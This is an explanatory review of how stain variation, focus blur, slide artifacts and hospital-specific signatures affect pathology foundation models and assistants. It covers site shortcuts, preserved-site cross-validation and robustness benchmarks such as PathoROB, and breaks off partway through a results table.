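# Stain variation, focus blur and slide artifacts in multimodal pathology models

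## What are stained slides, slide artifacts and pathology models?

Pathology is the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease by examining tissue, usually as a thin, dyed slice on a glass slide. For most of its history, pathologists examined these slides through a microscope. Scanners that photograph an entire slide appeared in the 1990s, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first one for primary diagnosis in 2017. Computer models of pathology also use these photographs, called whole-slide images, as input. Two laboratories can start with near-identical tissue and produce images that differ in color, sharpness and cleanliness, and these differences affect the same pixels that show signs of disease.

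### From tissue to whole-slide image

*GrandQC adaptation as an artificial intelligence tool for quantitative artifact detection* (Borrecho, Nina and colleagues, 2026) describes how a large private laboratory in Coimbra, Portugal, prepares its slides. Biopsies go into 4% buffered formaldehyde, which fixes the tissue, meaning that it halts decay and makes the tissue firmer. Overnight, a machine replaces the water in the tissue with paraffin wax. Technicians set each sample in a wax block and cut slices 3 micrometers (µm, thousandths of a millimeter) thick. Another machine stains the slices and mounts a glass coverslip over them. After a visual check, a scanner images the slides at 40× magnification, recording one pixel for every 0.26 µm of tissue. Other laboratories will do all of these steps slightly differently, including fixation.

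Tissue thickness also varies. Shah, Polónia and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features*, give a range of 2 to 5 µm in routine practice. Each laboratory picks its own value, and the technician's skill, blade wear and the calibration of the cutting instrument add further variation. To isolate the effect of thickness, they had one technician cut normal thyroid tissue from 16 surgical specimens at eight thicknesses from 0.5 to 10 µm, and stained everything in a single batch. Thicker sections were darker, since more tissue takes up more dye and light has farther to travel through it. The outlines of cell nuclei also became less distinct. Because the study used only benign tissue from one organ, the exact numbers may not apply to, say, a breast tumor, but there is little reason to expect the direction of the effects to reverse. Many laboratories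 don't record thickness, so researchers who later study their images can't correct for it.

Laboratories then stain the tissue, routinely with H&E, which combines hematoxylin, which colors nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which colors most other tissue pink. *Quantitative assessment of H&E staining for pathology* (2024) reports that dye uptake rose linearly with staining time on test slides coated with a dye-absorbing film. Staining varies even within one laboratory. Yagi (2011), in *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging*, cites an experiment by Gray and colleagues, who stained the same tissue repeatedly and measured the ratio of hematoxylin to eosin. Slides stained on the same day differed by 0.47% on average, and slides stained on different days by 8.32%. *Virtual Evaluation of Hematoxylin & Eosin via Digital Pathology Survey (VEED) Project* (2026) lists several causes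 of variation, including temperature, section thickness, dye solutions that degrade in storage, and individual pathologists' preferences for more of one dye or the other. Some of the variation is therefore deliberate, and there is no universally accepted objective standard for correct staining.

The coverslip, which is glass in some laboratories and plastic film in others, determines how flat the slide's surface is. Technicians attach it with a clear adhesive called the mountant, which can pool unevenly or trap air.

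In the last step, a scanner captures hundreds of overlapping pictures of the slide and stitches them together. *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) lists color response, resolution, compression and the software's own image processing as differences between scanner makes and models. Color response is the mapping from the light that reaches the sensor to the red, green and blue values in the file, so the same slide can look pinker from one scanner than from another. Compression discards fine detail to save space, since a piece of tissue 15 mm square fills more than three billion pixels at 0.26 µm per pixel. Most laboratories scan at 20× or 40×, and a 20× scan has half as many pixels along each side as a 40× scan.

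Differences in section thickness, stain strength, color response, resolution and compression affect more or less the entire slide, along with most other slides from the same laboratory. A fold or a speck of dust damages only one spot. These problems need different remedies because software can exclude a damaged spot from the analysis, but a slide with an unusual stain has no unaffected area to analyze instead. Blur is usually local, but a thick section or a poorly adjusted scanner can blur a whole slide.

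### Why uneven tissue goes out of focus

A lens renders sharply only what lies within a thin layer, its depth of field. Fine detail requires a lens with a high numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The textbook approximation for depth of field is the wavelength of the light divided by the numerical aperture squared, so a higher aperture makes the layer thinner. *Rapid and robust whole slide imaging based on LED-array illumination* (2019) puts the aperture of a typical scanner lens above 0.75. For green light, with a wavelength of 0.55 µm, an aperture of 0.75 gives a depth of field of 0.55 / 0.75², or about 1 µm, which agrees with the figure in a review by Bian, Guo and colleagues (2020), *Autofocusing technologies for whole slide imaging and automated microscopy*. A routine tissue section is 3 µm thick, so even a perfectly flat one wouldn't fit within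 the depth of field, and real tissue is uneven.

A pathologist at a microscope deals with this by turning the focus knob. A scanner normally records only one height at each place, so whoever opens the file later cannot refocus it. A careful way to choose the height is to photograph every field at several heights, calculate a sharpness score for each photograph and keep the best. Manufacturers avoid this method because it is slow, as Bian and colleagues show. At 20 pictures a second, five heights take a quarter of a second per field, so 500 fields take over two minutes, not counting the time to move the stage. Many commercial scanners finish a 15 mm square in about a minute or less.

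Most scanners therefore build a focus map by measuring focus at a limited set of points, joining the points into triangles and interpolating the heights in between. The map is wrong wherever the tissue between points is higher or lower than the interpolated height. Suppose the scanner finds best focus at the same height at two neighboring points, but the tissue halfway between them rises by 4 µm. The lens stays at the same height, and the raised tissue is several depths of field out of focus. Measuring more points would catch the rise but slow the scan. *An Automated Blur Detection Method for Histological Whole Slide Imaging* (2013) reported that each point took 2.8 seconds on one Hamamatsu scanner. Some newer scanners instead have a second, tilted sensor that measures focus continuously during the scan. The Coimbra laboratory's scanners come from such a product line, but blurred areas were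 still among the most frequent faults in its images.

Digitization can turn a harmless flaw in a slide into a problem. For example, a small bubble rarely troubles a pathologist at the microscope, according to *Potential quality pitfalls of digitalized whole slide image of breast pathology*, but it makes the slide's surface uneven, and the scanner then leaves nearby tissue out of focus.

### The types of slide artifact

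Pathologists call local faults of this kind artifacts, and almost every scanned slide has some. Weng, Seper and colleagues (2024) provide the most useful inventory in *GrandQC*. They built an open-source program that outlines artifacts on H&E slides, and they traced each type to the step that causes it. The table adds a few types from *Artificial Intelligence-Based Quality Assessment of Histopathology Whole-Slide Images within a Clinical Workflow* and *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology*.

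| Artifact | Usual origin | Appearance in the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue fold | Cutting, especially fast cutting | Dark band of doubled tissue, often blurred |
| Score line | Cutting; hard calcified material in the section can cause it | Lines running through the tissue |
| Air bubble | Mounting the coverslip | Visible rim, with blurred tissue nearby |
| Slide or coverslip edge | Mounting the coverslip | A line much like a bubble's rim |
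| Dark spot | Dust, dirt or scratches on or under the coverslip | Partly transparent mark, usually with focus intact |
| Thread or other foreign object | Contamination | Elongated object with blur around it |
| Pen mark | Someone wrote on the glass and nobody wiped it off | Ink across or beside the tissue |
| Out-of-focus region | Scanning, often after poor cutting or mounting | Fine detail missing |
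| "Venetian blind" stripes | Dirt on the camera lens, such as mountant | Evenly spaced vertical stripes |

Weng and colleagues class out-of-focus regions as the only artifact specific to digitization, but note that bad cutting or staining may be the underlying cause. A laboratory that finds a lot of blur therefore can't tell from the blur alone whether to service the scanner or the microtome (the cutting instrument).

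### The kinds of model

A whole-slide image is too large for a neural network to process at once, so software cuts it into square tiles, typically 224 or 256 pixels wide. Most models work on one tile at a time.

The basic component is the pathology encoder, also called a pathology foundation model. It turns a tile into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image, and is trained without labels. In the most common training method, DINOv2, engineers feed the network differently cropped and altered versions of the same picture and adjust it until the outputs agree. UNI was trained on about 100,000 slides and produces 1,024 numbers per tile. Virchow2 was trained on 3.1 million slides and produces 2,560. The H-optimus models, from the company Bioptimus, produce 1,536. The first was trained on 500,000 slides and its successor on more than a million. Researchers generally freeze an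 encoder after training, leaving its internal settings unchanged and building on its embeddings.

Researchers often use two simple tests to evaluate frozen embeddings. A linear probe is a classifier that uses a learned weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding to predict a label, such as tumor or normal tissue. A nearest-neighbor test gives a tile the label of the tiles whose embeddings are closest to its own. Both tests do little processing beyond the encoder's, so their scores mostly reflect how easily the label can be predicted from the embeddings.

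Vision-language encoders learn from captioned images. Training pulls each image's embedding toward that of its own caption and away from those of other captions, until images and text share one space. The best-known encoders are CONCH, trained on 1.17 million image-caption pairs, and PLIP, trained on 208,414, largely from pathologists' posts on Twitter (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026, *Foundation Models in Cancer Pathology*). The shared space allows zero-shot classification, which needs no labeled training examples. The user writes a description of each possible class, and the model picks the one whose embedding is closest to the image's.

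A diagnosis usually concerns the whole slide, which may hold thousands of tiles, so an aggregator combines the tile embeddings. In the common attention-based design, a small network gives each tile embedding hᵢ a weight aᵢ, with the weights summing to one. The slide's representation is the weighted average Σ aᵢhᵢ, from which a final layer makes its prediction. Researchers train a new aggregator for each task and keep the encoder frozen. Some groups have also pretrained the aggregator, using images alone for Prov-GigaPath and Virchow's tile embeddings with the text of pathology reports for PRISM. Tiles with larger weights affect the prediction more, so damaged tiles can do more harm if the aggregator gives them large weights.

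Pathology assistants answer questions about an image in words. Most follow LLaVA, the general-purpose design from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which connects an existing image encoder to an existing language model through a small layer. In *Quilt-LLaVA*, Seyfioglu, Ikezogwo and colleagues (2023) adapted this design in two stages. They first aligned the model with pathology on 723,000 image-text pairs from YouTube teaching videos, then trained it on 107,131 questions and answers drawn from the same kind of video. In *PathGen-1.6M*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built PathGen-LLaVA by replacing LLaVA's encoder with their own, which was trained on pathology, and keeping Vicuna as the language model. In *Patho-R1*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built the model of the same name from Qwen2.5-VL, a general model that already handled images. They continued its training on 3.5 million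 image-text pairs, fine-tuned it on 500,000 worked examples of diagnostic reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on 10,000 multiple-choice questions, rewarding correct answers in the required format.

None of these three contains UNI, Virchow2 or H-optimus. *A New Era in Computational Pathology* (2024) traces Quilt-LLaVA to the general-domain LLaVA, whose encoder learned from ordinary photographs and captions, so a finding about UNI is only indirect evidence about Quilt-LLaVA. The Patho-R1 team trained a separate pathology encoder on the same image-text pairs. Some other assistants do use pathology encoders. PA-LLaVA uses PLIP, and ANTONI-α, the whole-slide assistant in *Democratising Pathology Co-Pilots* (2025), bypasses its language model's built-in image encoder and uses features from a pathology encoder instead.

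General multimodal language models had no special pathology training but will still answer questions about a tissue image. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Pro, alongside the pathology assistants. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) describes an open model with the same sequence of encoder, connecting layer and language model as the pathology assistants.

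### How one tile becomes an answer

An example input to a LLaVA-type assistant is a tile 336 pixels square. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the processing steps for a model whose encoder accepts exactly that size.

1. The encoder divides the tile into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 patches. At the Coimbra scanner's resolution each covers under 4 µm of tissue, less than a typical nucleus.
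2. The encoder's layers compare the patches with one another and produce one vector (a list of numbers) per patch, v₁ to v₅₇₆.
3. A connecting layer, the projector, converts each vector to the length that the language model uses for words. In the original LLaVA this is a single matrix multiplication, H = W · Z, where Z holds the image vectors and W is learned. Later versions use a slightly deeper network.
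4. The converted vectors go in front of the words of the question, in one sequence.
5. The language model processes the whole sequence and predicts the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

A color shift affects all 576 patches from the first step. If it changes the encoder's output from Z to Z + D, the projector outputs W · Z + W · D, so the change reaches the language model unless W cancels it. Training could get the encoder to keep D small or the language model to ignore the change, but the architecture guarantees neither.

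Blur enters at the same place but does a different kind of harm by averaging neighboring pixels. Two tiles that differ only in the fine texture of their nuclei can become almost the same tile, and no later step can recover the difference. A speck of dust alters only a few patches at first, but the comparisons between patches in step 2 can spread its influence to the rest.

Image quality also matters earlier, in the training data. Sun and colleagues complain that images from PubMed articles lose clarity and that many YouTube frames are compressed screenshots of presentations, so an assistant may have been trained partly on poor images. It is hard to tell from the design alone whether that makes it more tolerant of poor images or just worse at fine detail.

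Stain variation, blur and slide artifacts don't affect the text of the question, which still reaches the language model intact. If the wording alone makes one answer likely, the assistant can give that answer even when the image is unusable. A correct answer is then no evidence that information from the image reached the language model.

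## Can a model tell which hospital a slide came from?

A model can usually tell which hospital a slide came from, with little effort from researchers. Each laboratory cuts, stains and scans slides in its own way, which gives them a consistent look, and a neural network can learn that look as readily as it learns the look of a tumor. Such a look is a site signature, a pattern in the image or in a model's embeddings that reveals the hospital or laboratory and is unrelated to the disease.

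In *Hidden Variables in Deep Learning Digital Pathology*, Schmitt, Maron and colleagues (2021) tested the effects of slide origin and scanner separately. They took melanoma slides from four German institutes, all scanned on the same type of scanner, and a network still identified the institute with 97.9% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each institute). The scanner type can't explain that result, which leaves slide preparation and perhaps differences between the patients. They also scanned the same 54 slides from one institute on two makes of scanner, and another network told the two sets of scans apart every time.

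### Site signatures in The Cancer Genome Atlas

Five months later, *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) reported the same problem in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), one of the field's most important data sets. TCGA is a public American collection of more than 20,000 slide images with clinical and genetic records. Hundreds of sites contributed samples, and many research groups have both trained and tested their models on these images.

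Howard and colleagues used slides from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer to train a network to predict the submitting site. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the network ranks a random slide from the site in question above a random slide from elsewhere, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average AUC ranged from 0.964 for squamous cell lung cancer to 0.998 for clear cell kidney cancer. A network that received only the patients' clinical characteristics averaged 0.623, so recorded differences between hospitals' patients account for little of the first network's performance.

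Stain normalization, the obvious remedy, recolors an image so that its stain resembles a chosen reference. Howard and colleagues tried two standard methods, Reinhard and Macenko, and two conversions to grayscale. The average AUC for predicting the site stayed above 0.850 with every method in every cancer type, so models could still predict the hospital even from grayscale images.

Their measurements of the images suggest why. Some described color, such as the average red value, and others described texture, meaning how the brightness of neighboring pixels varies together. In breast cancer, normalization reduced some of the color differences between sites, but the texture differences remained larger than any color difference. That makes sense if part of the signature comes from section thickness, sharpness or file compression, which recoloring doesn't remove.

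Howard and colleagues showed in a simulation that a small color change is enough to create a signature. They took slides from 69 breast cancer patients at a single hospital and raised the hue, saturation and brightness of the slides from 23 of those patients by at most 5%. The network identified the altered slides perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. The most effective normalization method lowered the AUC only to 0.934.

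This matters mainly because hospitals send different mixes of patients, so a model that can recognize the hospital can use it to help predict many things about the patient. In the breast cancer slides, patients' age and ancestry, the tumor's hormone receptor status, mutations in the gene TP53 and three-year progression-free survival (survival without the disease getting worse) all differed significantly between sites. The disease progressed within three years in most patients at only two sites. Cancer stage differed by site in all six cancers.

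### How a signature becomes a shortcut

Shortcut learning happens when a model relies on a pattern that accompanies the right answer in its training data but not in general. The standard example is a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A pathology model can take a similar shortcut by relying on signs of which hospital a slide came from.

In an invented example, hospital A contributes 100 slides with a pinkish stain, of which 80 show cancer, and hospital B contributes 100 slides with a more purple stain, of which 20 show cancer. A rule that ignores the tissue and calls every pink slide positive and every purple slide negative is right about 80 slides from each hospital, which gives it an accuracy of 80% and an AUC of 0.80. If the researchers set aside a random fifth of the slides for testing, the rule will score about 80% on those too, because both hospitals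 appear in the test set in about the same proportions. The rule therefore looks like a mediocre but promising cancer detector, even though it misses all 20 cancers at hospital B.

Hospital C, which uses a pinkish stain, then starts to use the model. Of its 100 slides, 50 show cancer. The rule labels all 100 positive, so its accuracy is 50%. If only 20 of the slides showed cancer, its accuracy would be 20%. Testing the rule on each hospital separately in the original data would have revealed the failure. Within A, or within B, the rule gives every slide the same answer, so its AUC is exactly 0.5.

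In Camelyon17, a public data set of breast cancer metastases, images from one hospital look pink and those from another look purple. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes how such a data set could become unbalanced if one hospital mostly did preventive examinations and another specialized in treating breast cancer. A real model trained on it would probably rely on both color and actual signs of tumors, which would make the problem harder to notice.

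### Preserved-site cross-validation

Cross-validation is the standard way to test a model when data are scarce. Researchers divide the patients into groups, called folds, then train the model on all but one fold and test it on the one left out. They repeat this until they have tested on every fold. In ordinary cross-validation, a hospital's patients end up in every fold, so a model that uses the color rule above still scores well. Howard and colleagues proposed putting all of a hospital's patients in the same fold, a method they call preserved-site cross-validation.

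The difficulty is that whole hospitals don't divide neatly. If all the sites with many positive cases land in one fold, the test becomes unfair in a different way. The method therefore searches for the most even division:

1. For each site, count the patients in every class of the outcome, for example those with a mutation and those without.
2. Consider the ways of assigning each site, undivided, to exactly one of the k folds. Howard and colleagues used three folds.
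3. For each assignment, calculate Error = Σ (N(f,c) − N(f)/k)², summed over all classes f and folds c. N(f,c) is the number of patients of class f in fold c, and N(f) is the number of patients of class f overall. The error is zero when every fold has an equal share of every class.
4. Pick the assignment with the smallest error. Optimization software does this without trying every possibility.
5. Train and test as in ordinary cross-validation, and average the AUCs.

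Suppose four sites have 40, 10, 30 and 20 positive patients, and 10, 40, 20 and 30 negative ones. With two folds, each fold should get 50 of each class. Pairing the first site with the second does this, so the error is 0. Pairing the first with the third gives one fold 70 positives and 30 negatives, and the other 30 positives and 70 negatives. Each of the four counts is then off by 20, so the error is 4 × 20² = 1,600.

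On the real data, the method balanced the folds as well as ordinary cross-validation did for 32 of 58 outcomes. The folds were seriously uneven for seven outcomes, all in colorectal cancer, where fewer sites contributed patients.

Keeping sites separate lowered the AUC by an average of 0.069 across the 58 outcomes, though the change varied widely between outcomes. Of the 56 outcomes that the models could predict with sites mixed, 51 became harder to predict and 20 were no longer predictable.

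| Predicted trait | Cancer | AUC, sites mixed | AUC, sites kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Lung, squamous cell | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Genetic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Three-year progression-free survival | Lung, squamous cell | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| RHOA mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Mucinous type | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

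Performance dropped much less for traits that a pathologist can see. It didn't drop for tumor grade in head and neck cancer or for HER2 status (whether a breast tumor overproduces a certain growth receptor), and it dropped only slightly for telling lobular from ductal breast cancer. The models could also still predict some mutations, including TP53 in several cancers. This is roughly what we would expect if the models used the site mainly when the tissue contained few other clues.

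Still, a drop in AUC doesn't prove that a model relied on the stain. Howard and colleagues point out that scanning, specimen processing and differences between patient groups could contribute, and that some of the mutations were rare enough for chance to matter. Preserved-site cross-validation can also hide a real link between tissue and outcome if that link exists at only one site.

They therefore looked for a more specific sign that a model was using site as a shortcut for ancestry. The University of Chicago was the only breast cancer site where most patients had African ancestry (17 of the 20 in this analysis). If a model had learned to associate Chicago's staining with African ancestry, it should misclassify Chicago's European patients more often when its training data included other Chicago slides. This did happen, but with only three European patients, the result is only suggestive.

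Preserved-site cross-validation also protects only against confounders that appear in the records. *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* (2026) makes the general objection that the method requires prior knowledge of the confounder. For instance, if two hospitals in different folds use the same model of scanner, a pathology model can rely on that scanner's signature and still pass the test.

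### Signatures in networks that nobody trained to find them

Howard and colleagues had trained their network specifically to recognize sites. In *Biased data, biased AI*, Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues (2023) asked whether that training was necessary. They ran 8,579 TCGA slides from 141 institutions through two networks of identical design. DenseNet had been trained on everyday photographs, and KimiaNet had been trained to classify cancer types on TCGA slides. They then trained a small additional network to predict the institution from each network's output.

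For the 24 institutions that had each contributed more than 1% of the slides, DenseNet's features identified the source institution with 70% accuracy and KimiaNet's with 86%. For smaller contributors, the accuracies were 53% and 75%. DenseNet had not been trained on pathology slides, yet its features already contained much of the information that distinguishes institutions. Training to classify cancers, as in KimiaNet, made the institution easier to identify.

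KimiaNet kept its advantage when Dehkharghanian and colleagues repeated the test within each cancer type, doing better in every one, by 14% on average. They ran this check because 57 institutions sent only one type of cancer, so a network that recognizes the cancer can sometimes work out the institution. Within a single cancer type, recognizing the cancer doesn't help. They concluded that KimiaNet had probably used the institution as a hint during training. Such a hint can leave many diagnoses possible. Memorial Sloan Kettering, for example, sent 18 cancer types, so knowing that a slide came from there only rules out the others.

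The signature also distorted image search, in which a pathologist submits a slide and the software returns the most similar ones. Ten of the 40 prostate cancer slides came from the University of Pittsburgh. The search returned the five closest matches for each of those ten, and 43 of the 50 results were also from Pittsburgh, compared with the 10 to 12 expected by chance.

KimiaNet is small by current standards. Newer pathology encoders, trained on far more slides from far more places, might learn to ignore the hospital. Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, tested nine of them, including UNI, Virchow and Prov-GigaPath. They used lung cancer slides from five TCGA sites and lymph node slides from two Dutch hospitals (the CAMELYON16 data set). Each set covered one organ and one disease to minimize biological differences.

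A linear probe identified the Dutch hospital almost perfectly with every encoder, and the TCGA site with over 90% accuracy with most encoders. After Reinhard or Macenko normalization, accuracy for most encoders was still over 97% for the Dutch hospital and over 80% for the TCGA site. Normalization reduced accuracy more in nearest-neighbor tests than in linear probes, which suggests that it removes the most prominent part of the hospital signature and leaves a subtler part that a trained probe can still find. More recent encoders, which usually do better on medical tasks, generally had stronger signatures.

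To locate the signature in the embeddings, Kömen and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of embeddings varies most. For UNI and Phikon, the ten strongest directions were almost as good as the full embedding for identifying the site. Traces of the signature were also spread over many other directions, so deleting a few directions wouldn't remove it.

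### From detecting a signature to showing that a model uses it

An embedding can reveal which hospital a slide came from without the diagnosis depending on the hospital. Suppose a tile has the embedding h, and the same tissue prepared at another hospital would have the embedding h + d. If d is much the same for every tile, a probe can learn to recognize it. A linear cancer classifier with weights w gives the two versions the scores w · h and w · h + w · d, so the hospital changes the score only if w · d is not zero.

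*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), a paper on recognizing the intentions of drones, formally distinguishes between a variable that can be read from an embedding and one that a classifier uses. A classifier uses a variable if forcing that variable to a different value changes the distribution of the classifier's predictions. Probes and nearest-neighbor tests don't change the variable's value, so they can't show use in this sense.

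Studies of other medical images show that a model can contain information about an image's source or the patient without relying on it. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) found that even an untrained network's output revealed where a brain scan came from, with a score of 0.98, higher than for the two pretrained networks it also tested. Since the untrained network had learned nothing, being able to identify the site from a network's output isn't evidence that the network learned to rely on it. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, trained many versions of each model, varying how much information about the patient's age their internal features contained. For a chest X-ray finding, versions with less age information treated age groups somewhat more equally, which suggests the model had been using age as a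 shortcut. For acne, the model contained a lot of age information and performed unequally across ages, but changing the amount of age information had no systematic effect on that inequality.

In pathology, Kömen and colleagues tested whether classifiers use hospital information. They trained linear cancer classifiers on embeddings of 30,000 tiles from the two Dutch hospitals and varied how closely cancer and hospital went together. In the balanced version, half the tiles from each hospital showed cancer. In the most extreme version, all the cancer came from one hospital and all the normal tissue from the other. The test set was always the reverse of the extreme version, with cancer only from the hospital that had supplied the normal tissue. A classifier that relies on tissue features should do well on this test set whichever version it was trained on. If it was trained on the extreme version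 and relies only on hospital differences, it should get every tile wrong.

Accuracy fell from over 90% with balanced training to below chance in the extreme version. Stain normalization reduced the drop, but accuracy stayed below chance. Nothing in the extreme version's training data indicates whether the task is to recognize cancer or hospitals, but test accuracy also dropped substantially in an intermediate version where the data did distinguish the two. There, five-sixths of one hospital's tiles and one-sixth of the other's showed cancer, so a hospital-only rule would have been right on just 83% of the training tiles, well below the accuracy possible from tissue. Newer encoders held up slightly better despite their stronger signatures, so the strength of a signature is a poor guide to how much it reduces accuracy. The experiment used only 28 slides from two hospitals known to differ sharply,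 and the effect could be smaller elsewhere.

In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) extended this to predictions for whole slides. They trained aggregators on the embeddings of six encoders, raised the correlation between hospital and diagnosis in five steps, and tested on slides with no such correlation. Performance generally fell as the correlation rose, across skin, breast and lung cancer. With the attention-based aggregator, balanced accuracy averaged over all correlation levels and all four data sets was 85% for CONCH and 76% for KEEP, both vision-language encoders, and 67% to 72% for the four image-only encoders. Training with captions may help, but not reliably, since KEEP scored 55% on CAMELYON16, lower than any image-only encoder.

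These experiments show what can happen when researchers build the correlation into the data. A test from *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) could help show whether a model has already learned the shortcut from an existing data set. Sharma applied it to age and sex in eye photographs and chest X-rays. He removes the directions that encode the trait from the embeddings, retrains the disease classifier and measures the drop in AUC. A drop alone is ambiguous, because removing age may also remove signs of disease that resemble aging. He therefore repeats the procedure on pairs of one sick and one healthy patient of similar age and the same sex, where those traits no longer predict the diagnosis. If the drop disappears, the classifier had been using a shortcut. On one glaucoma data set, removing age and sex lowered AUC by up to 0.09, and the drop was no longer detectable in 79 pairs matched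 on age. A pathology version would pair positive and negative slides from the same hospital.

The evidence for pathology assistants shows only that the hospital can be detected. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the TCGA site could be predicted from slide embeddings with an AUC of 0.955 for CONCH and 0.980 for TITAN, an encoder for whole slides. Developers of whole-slide assistants typically freeze the encoder before they train the language model, so any hospital signature in the embeddings is passed on to every later stage. The usual tests are also unlikely to expose a shortcut. In WSI-VQA, a set of questions about whole slides, the training and test portions have no patients in common, but every site in the test portion also appears in the training portion. An assistant that had learned which answers go with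 which hospital could therefore do well on it, just as the color rule did at hospitals A and B. The audit did not test whether any assistant does this.

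## Does tissue type or hospital dominate what the models encode?

Most pathology encoders produce embeddings that reveal both the tissue type and the hospital very well. For diagnosis, it matters more what happens when the two conflict. A tumor tile from hospital A shares its tissue type with tumor tiles from hospital B, but shares its staining and scanning with normal tiles from hospital A. If the encoder places it closer to the normal tiles, software that relies on similarity will tend to misclassify it. The robustness index measures how often this happens by checking each tile's nearest neighbors.

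### Computing the index for one tile

Take a tumor tile from hospital A, and suppose these are the ten tiles whose embeddings are closest to its own.

| Neighbor | Tissue | Hospital | In common with the tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tumor | A | Both |
| 2 | Tumor | A | Both |
| 3 | Normal | A | Hospital only |
| 4 | Tumor | A | Both |
| 5 | Tumor | B | Tissue only |
| 6 | Normal | A | Hospital only |
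| 7 | Tumor | A | Both |
| 8 | Normal | A | Hospital only |
| 9 | Tumor | B | Tissue only |
| 10 | Normal | B | Neither |

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) introduced the original version of the index, which divides the number of neighbors with the same tissue type by the number from the same hospital. Here six neighbors are tumor and seven come from hospital A, so the index is 6/7, or 0.86. For a whole data set, the index divides the totals of these two counts over all tiles. A score above 1 means neighbors share the tissue type more often than the hospital.

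PathoROB, a later benchmark, uses a different formula. It counts only neighbors that share either the tile's tissue type or its hospital, but not both, because the others don't show which had more influence. That leaves two tissue-only neighbors (5 and 9) and three hospital-only neighbors (3, 6 and 8). The index is the tissue-only share, 2/(2 + 3) = 0.40. It runs from 0 to 1, and at 0.5 the two kinds are equally common. PathoROB also excludes neighbors from the same slide as the tile.

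For any given set of neighbors, the two versions agree about which influence is stronger, because the ratio is below 1 exactly when the PathoROB score is below 0.5. But their values are not comparable, because neighbors that share both tissue and hospital pull the ratio toward 1 and have no effect on the PathoROB score. With 40 more tumor tiles from hospital A among the neighbors, the ratio would be 46/47, or 0.98, and the PathoROB score would still be 0.40. Similar values can therefore have opposite meanings. UNI's ratio of 0.88 means that the hospital had more influence than the tissue, while the highest PathoROB score in the benchmark's 2025 preprint, 0.877, means that there were about seven tissue-only neighbors for every hospital-only one.

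### Ten encoders and five cancers

De Jong and colleagues compared ten encoders on 2,000 tiles from TCGA slides of breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach cancer. The slides came from five sites, each of which contributed several of the cancers. They calculated the ratio from each tile's 50 nearest neighbors. Here it could range from about 1/4, for an encoder that identified the site perfectly and the cancer no better than chance, to about 4 for the reverse.

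Only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2. Virchow and UNI2-h scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. A newer version was not always an improvement, since Phikon-v2 scored lower than Phikon.

They also examined the errors of a nearest-neighbor classifier, using only breast and colon cancer because all five sites had contributed both. Whenever the classifier chose the wrong cancer, they checked which sites the neighbors with the wrong label came from. If site made no difference, a fifth would come from the tile's own site. The share was higher for every encoder, and with Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest neighbors with the wrong label came from the tile's own site. A typical error, then, is to label a breast tile as colon because it resembles colon tissue from the same site.

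We can't tell from this how many of the errors the site caused. The tiles showed ordinary-looking tissue, and de Jong and colleagues note that some may not contain enough information to identify the organ. Such a tile still has nearest neighbors, and without useful tissue features, the site may largely determine which tiles those neighbors are.

### PathoROB

Kömen, de Jong and ten co-authors then developed PathoROB, which *Nature Communications* published in June 2026. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of them work, describes it as four data sets with about 100,000 tiles, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centers. Three public sources supplied the images:

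- Camelyon has 20,400 tiles of tumor and normal lymph node tissue from two Dutch hospitals.
- TCGA 4×4 has 5,760 tiles of four cancer types from four centers.
- TCGA 2×2 has 94 small sets, each pairing two cancer types with two centers.
- Tolkach ESCA has 9,000 tiles of six kinds of esophageal tissue from three centers.

Within each of Camelyon, TCGA 4×4 and Tolkach ESCA, every combination of tissue and center has the same number of tiles, so neither label helps predict the other. If neighbors share a center more often than expected by chance, unequal numbers of slides can't be the reason.

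The team tested 20 encoders, and all had robustness problems. Linear probes identified the medical center with 88% to 98% accuracy. Larger encoders trained on more diverse data were the most robust, as were vision-language encoders. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) cites the preprint's robustness scores, which range from 0.463 to 0.877, and its correlation of 0.692 between training data size and robustness.

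A correlation of 0.692 is fairly strong, but encoders with more training data also tend to be larger and newer, so the correlation can't show that more slides would make a given encoder more robust. There are also clear exceptions. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, calculated PathoROB's index on three of its data sets for 20 encoders and for DINOv2-B, a model trained on ordinary photographs. The table shows some of their results.

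| Encoder | Camelyon | TCGA 4×4 | Tolkach ESCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
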